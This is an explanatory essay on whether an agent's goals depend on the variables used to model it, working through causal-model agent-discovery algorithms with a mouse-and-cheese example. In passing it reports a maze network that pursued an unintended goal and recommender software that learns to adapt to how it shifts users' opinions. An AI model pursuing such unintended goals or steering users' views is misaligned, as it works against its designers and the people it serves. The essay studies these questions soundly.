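# Whether an agent's goals are relative to the variables chosen to describe it

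## The question and the causal terms it needs

To say that a system has a goal is to say that it acts as it does because of an outcome its actions tend to bring about. If a mouse walks to a piece of cheese in the square to its right, most people would say that it wants the cheese. An observer could also say that it wants to be in the right-hand square, that it wants food and would have walked to a sunflower seed just as readily, or that it wants its hunger to end. Each description attaches the goal to a different quantity: whether the mouse gets the cheese, where it stands, whether it eats, or how hungry it is afterwards. As long as the cheese is on the right and there is no other food nearby, walking to the cheese achieves all four goals, so a mouse with any of them would take the same walk.

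Does the mouse have a goal regardless of how observers describe it, or only relative to the quantities an observer has picked? Psychologists faced a version of this question in the 1940s, when they argued over what a rat learns in a maze. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether goals belong to the system or to an observer's way of predicting it. AI safety researchers have taken up the question because a program may competently pursue a goal that nobody intended. Much of their work uses causal models, and a mouse with some cheese is a favourite example.

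### Variables and causal models

A variable is a quantity that can take any of several values. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses three variables to describe a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. *D* is the direction the mouse chooses, left or right. *X* is the square where it ends up. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1.

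These three variables, together with the values each can take, make up a variable set. Some authors call it a frame; Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, call it a signature. Kenton and colleagues require that a variable's values cover every possible case without overlapping, and that there be a clear procedure for measuring the variable and for setting it. They also require that no value of one variable rule out a value of another by logic alone. That would exclude a model with one variable for "the mouse is in the left square" and another for "the mouse is in the right square". Many variable sets meet these requirements. Hunger, the smell of the cheese or its flavour could each be a variable. The three that Kenton and colleagues chose include nothing about hunger, so someone using only those three could not state the hypothesis that the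 mouse wants its hunger to end.

A causal model consists of the variable set, a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which, and a rule for each variable that gives its value, or the probability of each value, given the values of its direct causes. For the icy grid, the graph is the chain *D* → *X* → *U*, because the choice affects the position and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. The rules are the probabilities above, and they determine how likely the mouse is to get the cheese under each choice. A mouse that aims right gets the cheese if it arrives on the right and the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9), or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead (0.25 × 0.1), for a total probability of 0.70. If it aims left, the probability is 0.30.

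### Interventions on values and on mechanisms

The arrows in a causal model represent claims about interventions, meaning what would happen if someone changed something from outside. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a garden sprinkler as an example in an introduction to causal models for readers in AI safety. The sprinkler influences the grass because turning it on would make tomorrow's grass greener, whereas making tomorrow's grass green would not affect today's sprinkler. Even a complete record of how often the sprinkler runs and how often the grass is green can't show the direction of influence, because the same frequencies would fit a model with the arrow pointing from sprinkler to grass and one with the arrow reversed. The two models give different predictions about what happens when someone turns the sprinkler on.

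An experimenter can intervene on a variable's value or on the rule that determines it. Lifting the mouse off the ice and putting it down in the left-hand square sets *X* to "left" on that occasion, whatever the mouse chose, but doesn't change how slippery the ice is or how the mouse chooses. Sprinkling sand on the ice, or putting the cheese mostly on the left from now on, changes a rule. To represent changes to rules, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule by which the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for *X* is how slippery the ice is, and the one for *U* is where the cheese tends to be.

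The mechanism variable for *D* is the mouse's policy, the rule by which its action depends on what it observes. On the icy grid the mouse observes nothing before it chooses, so its policy is to go left, go right, or pick at random with fixed odds. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) models a mouse that can see the cheese, on a grid without ice. The model's variables are the cheese's position (left or right with equal probability), the mouse's movement, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. This mouse's policy has to cover both positions, as in "go towards the cheese with probability 0.8". The two research groups, which share some members, chose different sets of variables, each sensible for its purpose.

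Values need to be separated from mechanisms because a mouse can respond to a change in a mechanism if it has a chance to learn about it. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing the mouse on the grid repeatedly. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the trials, and the policy is what the mouse settles on after it has finished learning. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The mouse then gets cheese with probability 0.30 if it aims right and 0.70 if it aims left, so a mouse that cares about cheese will learn to aim left. If the experimenter instead moves the mouse by hand in a single trial, the mouse has no chance to adapt in time.

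### Goals in a causal influence diagram

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an observer supposes a system is pursuing. On the icy grid, the supposed function *U* gives one point for cheese and none for no cheese, and a mouse that pursues it picks the policy with the highest expected score. Researchers commonly draw such a hypothesis as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three kinds of variables. The agent controls the decision variables (squares) and tries to maximize the utility variables (diamonds). The rest are chance variables (circles), which take their values from the rules of the model. A dashed arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it chooses. The diagram does not specify a rule for the decision, and adding a policy as that rule turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model.

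In the diagram for the icy grid, *D* is a square, *X* a circle and *U* a diamond. This labelling represents a mouse whose terminal goal, the outcome it pursues for its own sake, is cheese. Position is an instrumental goal, which the mouse pursues only because the right position gets it cheese. If the mouse got cheese wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to care about the ice. "Terminal" describes only the role of cheese in this model. If the model also included hunger, cheese might turn out to be instrumental.

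Jørgensen and colleagues object to drawing utility as a variable in these diagrams. If two agents both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting it high and the other wanting it low, their separate utility variables would be logically tied, since each is calculated from the same number, and causal models do not allow that. They therefore keep utility out of the graph and treat it as a function of the variables already there. On their account, stating a goal means saying which variables the function depends on and how. Those variables are the target variables, whose values the system supposedly cares about.

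The notation allows a modeller to choose the wrong target. A modeller could equally give the mouse a utility of 1 for ending up in the right-hand square and 0 for the left. Because the cheese is usually on the right, this mouse and the cheese-seeking mouse both aim right. Their behaviour differs only when the cheese moves, since the cheese-seeker learns to aim left while the square-seeker keeps aiming right. Kenton and colleagues note that modellers often assume a diagram without much justification, and they devised an algorithm that infers the labels from the results of interventions.

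### Why observed behaviour is not enough

Watching a system shows what it does under the conditions that happen to hold. Saying that it acts for the sake of an outcome also implies something about what it would do under other conditions. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. An observer who looked only at the rock and the flow might credit the rock with the goal of keeping the pipe shut. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size and the water would run past it. By contrast, if a firm that sets its price to maximise profit learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

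Animal psychologists separately reached a similar standard. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of that research, counts learned behaviour as goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal desires that outcome at the time. Testing these conditions requires experiments. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for drops of a chocolate or vanilla drink, giving some two days on the final schedule and others seven. Both groups learned the task. Before each of two tests on different days, the researchers let each mouse drink its fill, once of the flavour it had worked for and once of the other. The briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Since they had drunk freely on both days, general fullness cannot explain the difference,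 so the flavour itself must have mattered to them. The mice with longer training pressed about equally on both days.

In another session, Manusky and colleagues changed the effect of pressing, so that the drink came by itself every 20 seconds and each press restarted the wait. This is an intervention on a mechanism, and a mouse can discover the change for itself. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and earned fewer drinks. An observer who had seen only the training sessions would have had little evidence that the two groups were pressing for different reasons, or that one of them had largely stopped pressing for any reason.

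Interventions can also separate two candidate goals. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reviews experiments in which a rat always enters a cross-shaped maze from the north and always finds food in the west arm. The rat may have learned to go to a certain place or to turn right, and its training runs look the same either way. Starting the rat from the south distinguishes these possibilities, because a right turn now leads east. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same ambiguity in a neural network trained to steer a cartoon mouse through mazes where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese in random places, the network steered the mouse past it to the corner.

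*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network from the same project that was trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes it sometimes headed for the corner and sometimes for the cheese, so neither variable alone accounts for its behaviour. These tests also differ from the one that Kenton and colleagues have in mind, because the network had stopped learning before anyone moved the cheese. The experiment therefore showed which features the finished policy relied on, but not whether the network would have adapted.

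### Three things that relativity could mean

Several of these researchers hold that goals, or agency in general, are relative to the choice of variables. That can mean three different things.

*Relativity of description* is the claim that the same goal is worded differently in different variable sets. For example, a mouse's goal of getting cheese can be described in one model as making "cheese obtained" true, and in another as making "my position" equal "the cheese's position".

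*Relativity of evidence* is the claim that what anyone can learn about a system's goal depends on the variables they measure. An experimenter who records which square the mouse enters, but not where the cheese is, cannot tell whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or a particular square.

*Relativity of fact* is the claim that a system has a goal only relative to a set of variables. On this view, even once every experiment is done, the mouse wants cheese relative to one set and an end to hunger relative to another, and there is no further fact about which it really wants.

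Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the third. A room's temperature has one number in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and a person without a thermometer may not know either, but few would conclude that there is no fact about how warm the room is. Anyone who argues that goals are relative to variables therefore has to show which of the three claims their argument supports, and published statements do not always make this clear. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write that agency is relative to the frame that a model's variables define. Their example is a Mr Jones whose sprinkler has broken. He has no agency in a model whose only action is turning on the sprinkler, though he may still be free to walk around his garden. This example is compatible with there being an ordinary fact about Mr Jones that the small model leaves out.

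*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency needs a reference frame, which includes a set of causal variables, a boundary around the system and a principle for deciding which goals count as meaningful. The paper also holds that the choice of frame is arbitrary. If nothing in the world favours one frame over another, the claim is hard to read as anything weaker than relativity of fact, though the word "measurement" might suggest relativity of evidence.

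## Inferring a goal by changing what actions lead to

One way to infer a system's goal is to change what its actions lead to, one causal link at a time, and see which changes make it act differently. Kenton and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. The user supplies a set of variables and the results of intervening on them, and the procedure returns a causal influence diagram that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities.

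### What the definition requires

The procedure relies on the counterfactual definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A mouse whose cheese never moves is still an agent if it would have learned to go elsewhere had the cheese moved. The system must also be able to find out about the change.

Good results alone do not show that a system is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if an observer may credit a system with any utility function at all, then everything is an agent. Even a rock behaves optimally under a utility function that assigns the same score to every outcome. This description is never wrong because it makes no predictions about what the rock will do. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues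 build a similar requirement into their test, which never labels a system that doesn't respond to any change.

They also compare their definition with an earlier proposal by Orseau and colleagues, on which a system is an agent if an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a system with a single two-way choice has behaviour too simple to shorten any further. They add that the proposal considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly could pass. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a later score, also starts from how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour.)

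### Mechanised causal models

A mechanised causal model has one layer for the ordinary variables and another for their mechanism variables. Arrows in the ordinary layer, such as those from choice (*D*) to position (*X*) to cheese (*U*), show the course of a single trial. Each mechanism variable has an arrow into the ordinary variable whose rule it sets. Mechanisms can also have arrows to one another, and these carry the information about goals. The icy grid has two, from the ice to the policy and from the cheese placement to the policy, because a mouse that wants cheese will adapt to both. Only the mechanism layer can contain loops, since two agents can each adapt to the other's policy.

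The arrows between mechanisms run against the order of events within a trial. The mouse chooses before it finds the cheese, but the arrow runs from the cheese placement to the policy because the mouse learned in earlier trials where the cheese tends to be.

Causal modellers often rule out such arrows by assuming that each mechanism is independent of the others. Kenton and colleagues give the example of altitude and air temperature. Countries differ in altitude, but the same physical law relates altitude to temperature in all of them. An agent's policy, however, can change when other mechanisms change, so Kenton and colleagues warn against assuming independent mechanisms in data that agents helped to produce.

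The two-layer construction comes from game theory. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, start with a diagram whose decisions and utilities the modeller has labelled. They add a "rationality relation" for each decision, which lists the policies an agent might choose given all the other mechanisms. The usual relation is best response, which allows any policy with the highest expected utility. They assume that every agent knows the rules of the game. Kenton and colleagues start without the labels and try to recover them from experiments.

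Agents can adapt to an intervention on a mechanism, but an intervention on a variable's value comes too late for them to adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this distinction to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions, as when an experimenter sands the ice while one mouse is watching and another is not.

### Structural interventions and terminal edges

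A mouse that wants cheese responds to both the ice and the cheese placement, so its response alone does not show which variable it cares about for its own sake. To separate them, Kenton and colleagues use a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's rule so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. For example, the experimenter could give the mouse cheese in a randomly chosen half of all trials, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse's position then has no effect on whether it gets cheese, and the mouse can learn this because the new rule holds in every trial.

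Suppose there is an arrow from the mechanism of a variable *W* to the mechanism of a variable *V*. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. The mechanism of *V* still responds to the mechanism of *W* after the experimenter has cut *W* off from everything it directly affects.
2. The mechanism of *V* no longer responds to the mechanism of *W* once the experimenter has cut *V* off from everything *V* directly affects.

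If the response continues after *W* is cut off from its effects, the system's goals include *W* itself, not only what *W* leads to. If the response stops when *V* is cut off from its effects, *V* was adapting because of those effects, since a rule that changed for some other reason would keep changing.

An example from recommendation software shows why the condition on *V* is needed. Critics worry that such software may push users towards extreme opinions because extreme users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the software for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In the diagram for this proposal, no arrow runs from the user's later opinion to the reward, so the software seems to have no incentive to change that opinion. Kenton and colleagues point out that companies commonly build such user models from past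 clicks. If users began to react differently to recommendations, the click records would change, and a model built from them would predict different clicks for the same recommendations. The software would then learn a different policy.

There is therefore an arrow from the mechanism of the later opinion to the mechanism of the reward. This arrow is not terminal, because the reward has no further effects in the model and its rule would respond anyway, so no one in the model chooses the reward rule. But there is a path from the users' reactions through the reward rule to the software's policy, which the original diagram could not show. On this reading of the proposal, the software adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which is what the designers wanted to avoid.

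### Two algorithms

Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised graph and finds its terminal edges. For each ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms, it holds every other variable fixed by intervention and sets the first variable to different values. If this changes the probabilities of the second variable's values for at least one way of fixing the others, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out discovery.

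The icy grid has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs. If each variable had only two settings, there would be 16 ways to fix the other four variables for each pair, and at most 480 comparisons in total. Each additional two-valued variable would double the number of ways to fix the rest. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods may exist for systems that meet extra assumptions.

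The algorithm then sorts the arrows into three groups: between ordinary variables, between mechanisms, and from a mechanism to an ordinary variable. Each ordinary variable must have exactly one mechanism pointing to it. If any does not, the variables supplied do not form a mechanised model, and the algorithm stops with an error. Otherwise it tests each arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions for a terminal edge. It marks the arrow as terminal if the response remains when the variable at the arrow's start is cut off, and removes the mark if the response also remains when the variable at its end is cut off.

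Algorithm 2 turns this graph into an influence diagram without further experiments. For each terminal edge from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V*, it labels *V* a decision and *W* a utility. All other variables are chance variables. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them. If the graph has no terminal edges, the result is an ordinary causal model without agents.

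### The icy grid in numbers

Write *p* for the probability that the mouse goes the way it chose, and *q* for the probability that the cheese is on the right. A mouse that aims right gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and one that aims left gets it with probability (1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second from the first gives

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

Aiming right is better when this product is positive, which happens when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. With the original values of 0.75 and 0.9, the product is 0.4, which equals the difference between 0.70 and 0.30.

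| *p* (ice) | *q* (cheese placement) | Cheese if aiming right | Cheese if aiming left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |

If the experimenter starts from the top row and changes only the ice, so that the mouse slides the opposite way three times out of four, a cheese-seeking mouse learns to aim left, and Algorithm 1 draws an arrow from the ice to the policy. Changing only the cheese placement also makes the mouse learn to aim left, and the algorithm draws an arrow from the cheese placement to the policy. Smaller changes can fail to reveal these dependencies. If the experimenter only made the ice a little more slippery, lowering *p* from 0.75 to 0.60, the mouse would keep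 aiming right, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it ignores the ice.

The experimenter next tests whether the arrow from the ice is terminal. To make cheese independent of position, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese in half of all trials, wherever it is. Aiming right and aiming left now both lead to cheese with probability 0.5, whatever the ice is like, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy when the experimenter changes the ice from 0.75 to 0.25. The arrow from the ice is therefore not terminal, and position is only instrumental.

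The arrow from the cheese placement passes both tests. Getting cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut off after it, and the mouse still responds to the placement. If the experimenter instead cuts the choice off from position, by carrying the mouse to a random square every time, aiming left and aiming right again bring equal amounts of cheese, so the mouse stops responding to where the cheese tends to be. Algorithm 2 labels *D* a decision, *U* a utility and *X* a chance variable.

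The same tests distinguish this mouse from one that wants to be in the right-hand square and from one that aims right out of fixed habit, although all three aim right on the original grid.

| Change to the grid | Wants cheese | Wants the right-hand square | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice usually reverses the chosen direction | switches to left | switches to left | keeps aiming right |
| Cheese usually on the left | switches to left | keeps aiming right | keeps aiming right |
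| Cheese at fixed odds everywhere, then ice reversed | no change | switches to left | no change |
| Variable labelled as utility | *U* | *X* | none |

The labels identify the target variable but not what the mouse wants from it. A mouse that hated cheese would aim left on the original grid and switch to the right whenever a cheese-seeking mouse switched to the left. Algorithm 1 checks only whether the policy changes, so it would draw the same arrows for both mice. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to look at which way each mouse goes.

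Cutting off a variable is necessary on the icy grid because position and cheese lie on one causal chain, so interfering with either would change the behavior of a mouse that wanted only cheese. A simpler test can suffice when two effects of an action lie on separate branches. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) gives the example of a smoker whose smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. A person who smokes for pleasure would quit if smoking stopped being pleasurable, but would carry on if it stopped leaving tar. Interfering with each effect separately therefore shows which one the smoker intends.

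### The assumptions and the theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms give the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. If each decision is linked to the utilities of the same agent that it affects, the links form one separate cluster for each agent, with at least one decision and one utility in it.
2. Agents always choose a policy with the highest expected utility, in every situation they could face and after every intervention on a mechanism.
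3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges, so nothing else adapts for the sake of its effects.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule relating it to its direct causes.

By the theorem, if a system is a game that satisfies these assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 on the results of all possible interventions recovers the game's diagram. The algorithms label every decision and utility correctly and assign each to the correct agent.

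The proof depends on the experimenter's freedom to set the rules. On the icy grid, the experimenter could remove the ice and always put the cheese on the right. The mouse's choice then fully determines whether it gets cheese, so a mouse that maximises cheese must aim right. If the experimenter instead always puts the cheese on the left, the mouse must switch. In larger models, the experimenter can make each variable on the path from a decision to a utility copy the one before it, and then reverse the last rule. Every true utility can therefore be detected by a change of policy. A variable that is not a utility can matter to an agent only through its effects. Once the experimenter has cut those off, no agent gains by responding to the variable, and the fixed order of preference prevents agents from switching for no reason.

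That last point depends heavily on the assumption about ties. When cheese comes at fixed odds everywhere, the mouse has no reason to prefer either direction. If it happened to switch from right to left while the experimenter was changing the ice, the algorithm would count this as a response and label position a utility. The algorithm also uses exact probabilities, so any difference counts. With a real mouse and a limited number of trials, an experimenter would need a statistical threshold to decide whether a difference was real.

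Identifying a decision requires weaker conditions than getting the whole diagram right. Kenton and colleagues say that Algorithm 2 will identify a decision if the model includes either a utility the decision affects or a variable on the path to that utility, and the agent cares enough about the included variable for its mechanism to shape the policy. Some available interventions must also change the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Under these conditions, the algorithm may also label some variables as decisions when they are not.

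Compagno and Zennaro assume that an agent responds in a fixed way to the variable it is trying to influence, but not that it acts optimally. They also assume that the agent knows the true causal structure and that background conditions barely change while it acts. They object to representing an intention as a variable in the causal model for two reasons. First, this can create a loop, as when room temperature affects someone's intention, which affects the heater, which affects the temperature. Second, it makes the agent a mechanism of the system, when in their view agents act on a system from outside. Kenton and colleagues keep such loops out of the ordinary variables, but they represent the agent's policy as a mechanism inside the model, so the second objection would apply to it.

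The theorem takes the experimenter's choice of variables as given, which is its important feature for the question of relativity. It assumes that there is a true diagram over those variables and shows how to recover the diagram's labels. In the abstract of the journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) say that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". They also say in the original paper that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes.

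### Two cases in which the labels come out wrong

Kenton and colleagues report two kinds of system that break the assumption about separate clusters. They believe that in both kinds, Algorithm 1 finds the right mechanised graph and the error arises when Algorithm 2 uses that graph to assign labels.

In one case, called an assistance game, a person and a robot share a utility, meaning that both want the same outcome to go well. Each makes two decisions that affect the outcome. The person knows their own preferences, but the robot has to infer them from what the person does. Since all four decisions affect the shared utility, terminal edges connect them into one cluster, and Algorithm 2 identifies the right goal but finds one agent instead of two. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might separate the two agents by examining how the decisions' policies depend on one another.

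In the other case, an agent's decision affects its utility only through its reputation. Suppose a manager cares only about output and decides whether to use company funds to pay bonuses for hard work. A worker, who likes money and dislikes effort, decides how hard to work without knowing whether the manager will pay this time. The manager's choice on a given day cannot affect that day's output, because the worker has already decided. But workers will work harder for a manager known for paying bonuses than for one known for refusing.

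Algorithm 2 labels the worker's decision and utility correctly but treats the manager's decision and output as chance variables. This is because the method defines a best response by comparing the manager's possible policies while holding the worker's policy fixed, so every bonus policy brings the same output. The assumptions about optimal choice and ties then rule out a manager who pays bonuses to build a reputation. A real manager might well do so, and an observer who trusted the labels would miss the manager's goal. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence and how to extend the algorithm to them.

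### Mechanisms that nobody can change

The method requires someone to divide the world into ordinary variables and mechanisms. In a comment on the summary that Kenton and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ryan Carey argued that the definition works well once the variables are neatly divided, but that a physical system does not come with such a division. For instance, it is unclear whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

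A related objection concerns mechanisms that nobody can change. Someone observing a mouse sees where it goes and whether it finds cheese, but not "the probability that the cheese is on the right". If no one can alter that probability, and the only evidence for it is the events it is supposed to explain, then it looks like the modeller's invention. On this view, the mechanism is someone's belief, and the arrow should be reversed to run from the events to the belief.

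Kenton and colleagues answer the objection by treating mechanisms as summaries of many trials. Their example is a gambler who repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a payout. In the full model, the payout odds in the first round affect the first payout, which affects the gambler's policy in the second round. These arrows all run forward in time, and the policy depends on observed events, as the objection requires. Kenton and colleagues then drop the first round's choice and payout from the model, which leaves an arrow directly from the first round's odds to the second round's policy. Finally, they merge the odds of the two rounds into one variable and the policies into another, leaving a single arrow from the odds to the policy.

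This gives mechanisms a checkable meaning. A modeller sets the odds by fixing them in every round, and measures the gambler's policy by recording many choices after learning has settled, although an exact measurement would take infinitely many. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers behind the method, gave Carey the same answer, saying that a repeated game yields a natural division once its ordinary variables are known. The paper also requires that the modeller know how to measure and set every mechanism. A probability that no one could alter even in principle fails this requirement, so the paper is consistent with the objection on that point.

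The answer works less well for events that happen only once. A general who fights a single campaign never develops a long-run policy, and no one can rerun it with different stakes. Asked about the computation required, Everitt said that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant. On that view, a claim about the general's goal is a claim about what would happen in trials that nobody will run. The claim can still be true or false, but the evidence for it has to come from something other than the algorithm.

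Repeated trials also leave it unclear what counts as a change of policy. On the icy grid, the mouse can't see the cheese when it chooses, so moving the cheese to the left changes its policy. A mouse that can see the cheese may already follow the policy "go towards the cheese", which remains best wherever the cheese tends to be. Moving the cheese then changes what this mouse does but not its policy, and Algorithm 1 draws no arrow from the cheese placement. To change this mouse's policy, the experimenter would have to change what approaching the cheese leads to, for instance by rewarding the mouse for walking away from it.

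It is harder to tell whether a system is an agent when it adapts quickly. A language model whose training has ended might still revise its plan within a single session after the rules of a simulated world change. If a trial is the whole session, the model is following one fixed policy in response to new observations, but if a trial is one step within the session, the model has changed its policy and may count as an agent. The modeller has to choose the length of a trial before running any experiment, and that choice can affect whether the same system counts as an agent.

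Compagno and Zennaro propose a way to look for agents without changing any mechanism, but their method depends even more on having the right model. In their example, the weather and a heater both affect a room's temperature, and neither affects the other. In all four observations, the room is warm, and the heater is on in bad weather and off in good weather. If the causal model is correct, this pattern suggests that someone is watching the temperature and switching the heater on when needed. As Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge, the model might be missing an arrow from the weather to the heater. A sensor that turned the heater on in bad weather would produce the same four observations.

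## How the inferred goal changes when variables are added, removed or merged

The theorem about the two discovery algorithms guarantees correct labels for whatever variables an observer supplies, but the correct labels can change if the observer supplies different variables. Kenton and colleagues describe two ways this happens. If the outcome an agent cares about is missing from the model but some of its direct causes are present, the algorithms label those causes as utilities. If the agent's choice is missing but some of its direct effects are present, the algorithms label those effects as decisions.

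Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how the inferred goal depends on the variables in the model. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the readings are correct or not. In a model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the designer would draw a different blueprint if builders read blueprints by another convention or if people measured temperature on another scale. The blueprint is therefore a decision and correctness is the utility. In a model without the blueprint, a change of scale still leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision. In a model without correctness, the blueprint is a decision and the designer's goal is a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable, and people talk in all three ways.

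### Removing variables from the icy grid

On the icy grid, the algorithms label the mouse's choice a decision, its position a chance variable and the cheese a utility. Suppose an observer records only the choice and the position. The cheese is still on the right nine times in ten, but it is now an unrecorded part of the background. When the experimenter reverses the ice, the mouse still learns to aim left, so there is still an arrow from the ice to the policy.

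In the full model, this arrow was not terminal, because the mouse stopped responding to the ice once the experimenter gave out cheese at fixed odds everywhere. In the smaller model, position has no effects to cut off, so the response remains. The arrow also meets the other condition, because a mouse that someone carries to a random square has no reason to adapt its choice to the ice. The arrow is now terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels position a utility.

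The label fits what this observer sees, which is a mouse that seems to want to be in the right-hand square. With the original ice, the mouse aims right and arrives there in 75% of trials. With the reversed ice, it aims left and slides to the right, again in 75% of trials. If someone moved the cheese, an observer without a variable for it would see the mouse start aiming left although the ice had not changed. This would suggest to the observer that the model lacked something, but wouldn't show what was missing.

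If the observer records position and cheese but not the choice, position has no cause in the model, and its mechanism is how often the mouse ends up on each side. When the experimenter starts placing the cheese mostly on the left, the share of trials in which the mouse ends up on the right falls from 75% to 25%, so the model has an arrow from the cheese placement to the mechanism for position. The arrow is terminal because cheese has no effects in the model and because the mouse would stop adapting if its position made no difference to whether it got cheese. Position is now a decision, and cheese is the utility.

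This model also attributes the effect of the ice to the mouse's choices. An agent that could choose its square directly would always choose the better one and get cheese with probability 0.9, whereas the mouse gets it with probability 0.70. To this observer, the mouse seems to choose the worse square a quarter of the time. The theorem assumes that agents choose optimally, so its guarantee does not cover this model, although the two tests still identify position as the decision.

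Removing position has a smaller effect, because the choice is still a decision and cheese is still the utility. But the ice and the cheese placement merge into one mechanism, which gives the probability of cheese for each choice. Reversing the ice and moving the cheese both swap these two probabilities, so the observer could not tell which the experimenter had done.

Leaving out some variables can make the algorithms find no agent. A model that contains only the choice has no other mechanism for the policy to respond to. In a less extreme case, the mouse can see the cheese and the grid has no ice. If an observer records where the cheese is and which way the mouse goes, but not whether it gets the cheese, the algorithms still find no agent. The observer sees the mouse head for the cheese in every trial, but moving the cheese never changes the mouse's policy.

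In a comment under the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton said he had no results on coarse-graining but expected that a coarse-grained model would still contain some agent, though the number of agents and the labels might change. The example of the seeing mouse shows that some ways of dropping variables leave no agent. In the paper, Kenton and colleagues say more cautiously that coarse-graining may affect whether the algorithms discover agents, and Abel and colleagues cite such cases in their argument that agency depends on a frame.

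### Adding hunger

None of these models mentions hunger. Suppose that the mouse on the icy grid wants its hunger to end and goes to the cheese only for that reason. Let *a* be the probability that its hunger ends if it gets the cheese, and *b* the probability that it ends otherwise. Aiming right rather than left then changes the probability that the hunger ends by

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)(*a* − *b*),

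where *p* is again the probability that the mouse goes the way it chose and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the original grid gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the mouse aims right.

The experimenter can now change the effect of cheese. If the cheese is made of filler without nutrients and the experimenter feeds the mouse whenever it misses the cheese, *a* falls to 0.1 and *b* rises to 0.9. The expression becomes −0.32, and the mouse learns to aim left. The resulting arrow from the mechanism for hunger to the policy is terminal, so hunger is a utility.

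To test cheese, the experimenter cuts hunger off from it, for instance by using the filler and feeding the mouse after a random half of all trials. Then *a* and *b* are equal, and the expression is zero wherever the cheese is. The mouse stops responding to the cheese placement, and Algorithm 2 labels cheese a chance variable. The same mouse gets these labels in the different models:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | Chance |
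|---|---|---|---|
| choice, position, cheese, hunger | choice | hunger | position, cheese |
| choice, position, cheese | choice | cheese | position |
| choice, cheese | choice | cheese | none |
| choice, position | choice | position | none |
| position, cheese | position | cheese | none |
| choice | none | none | choice |

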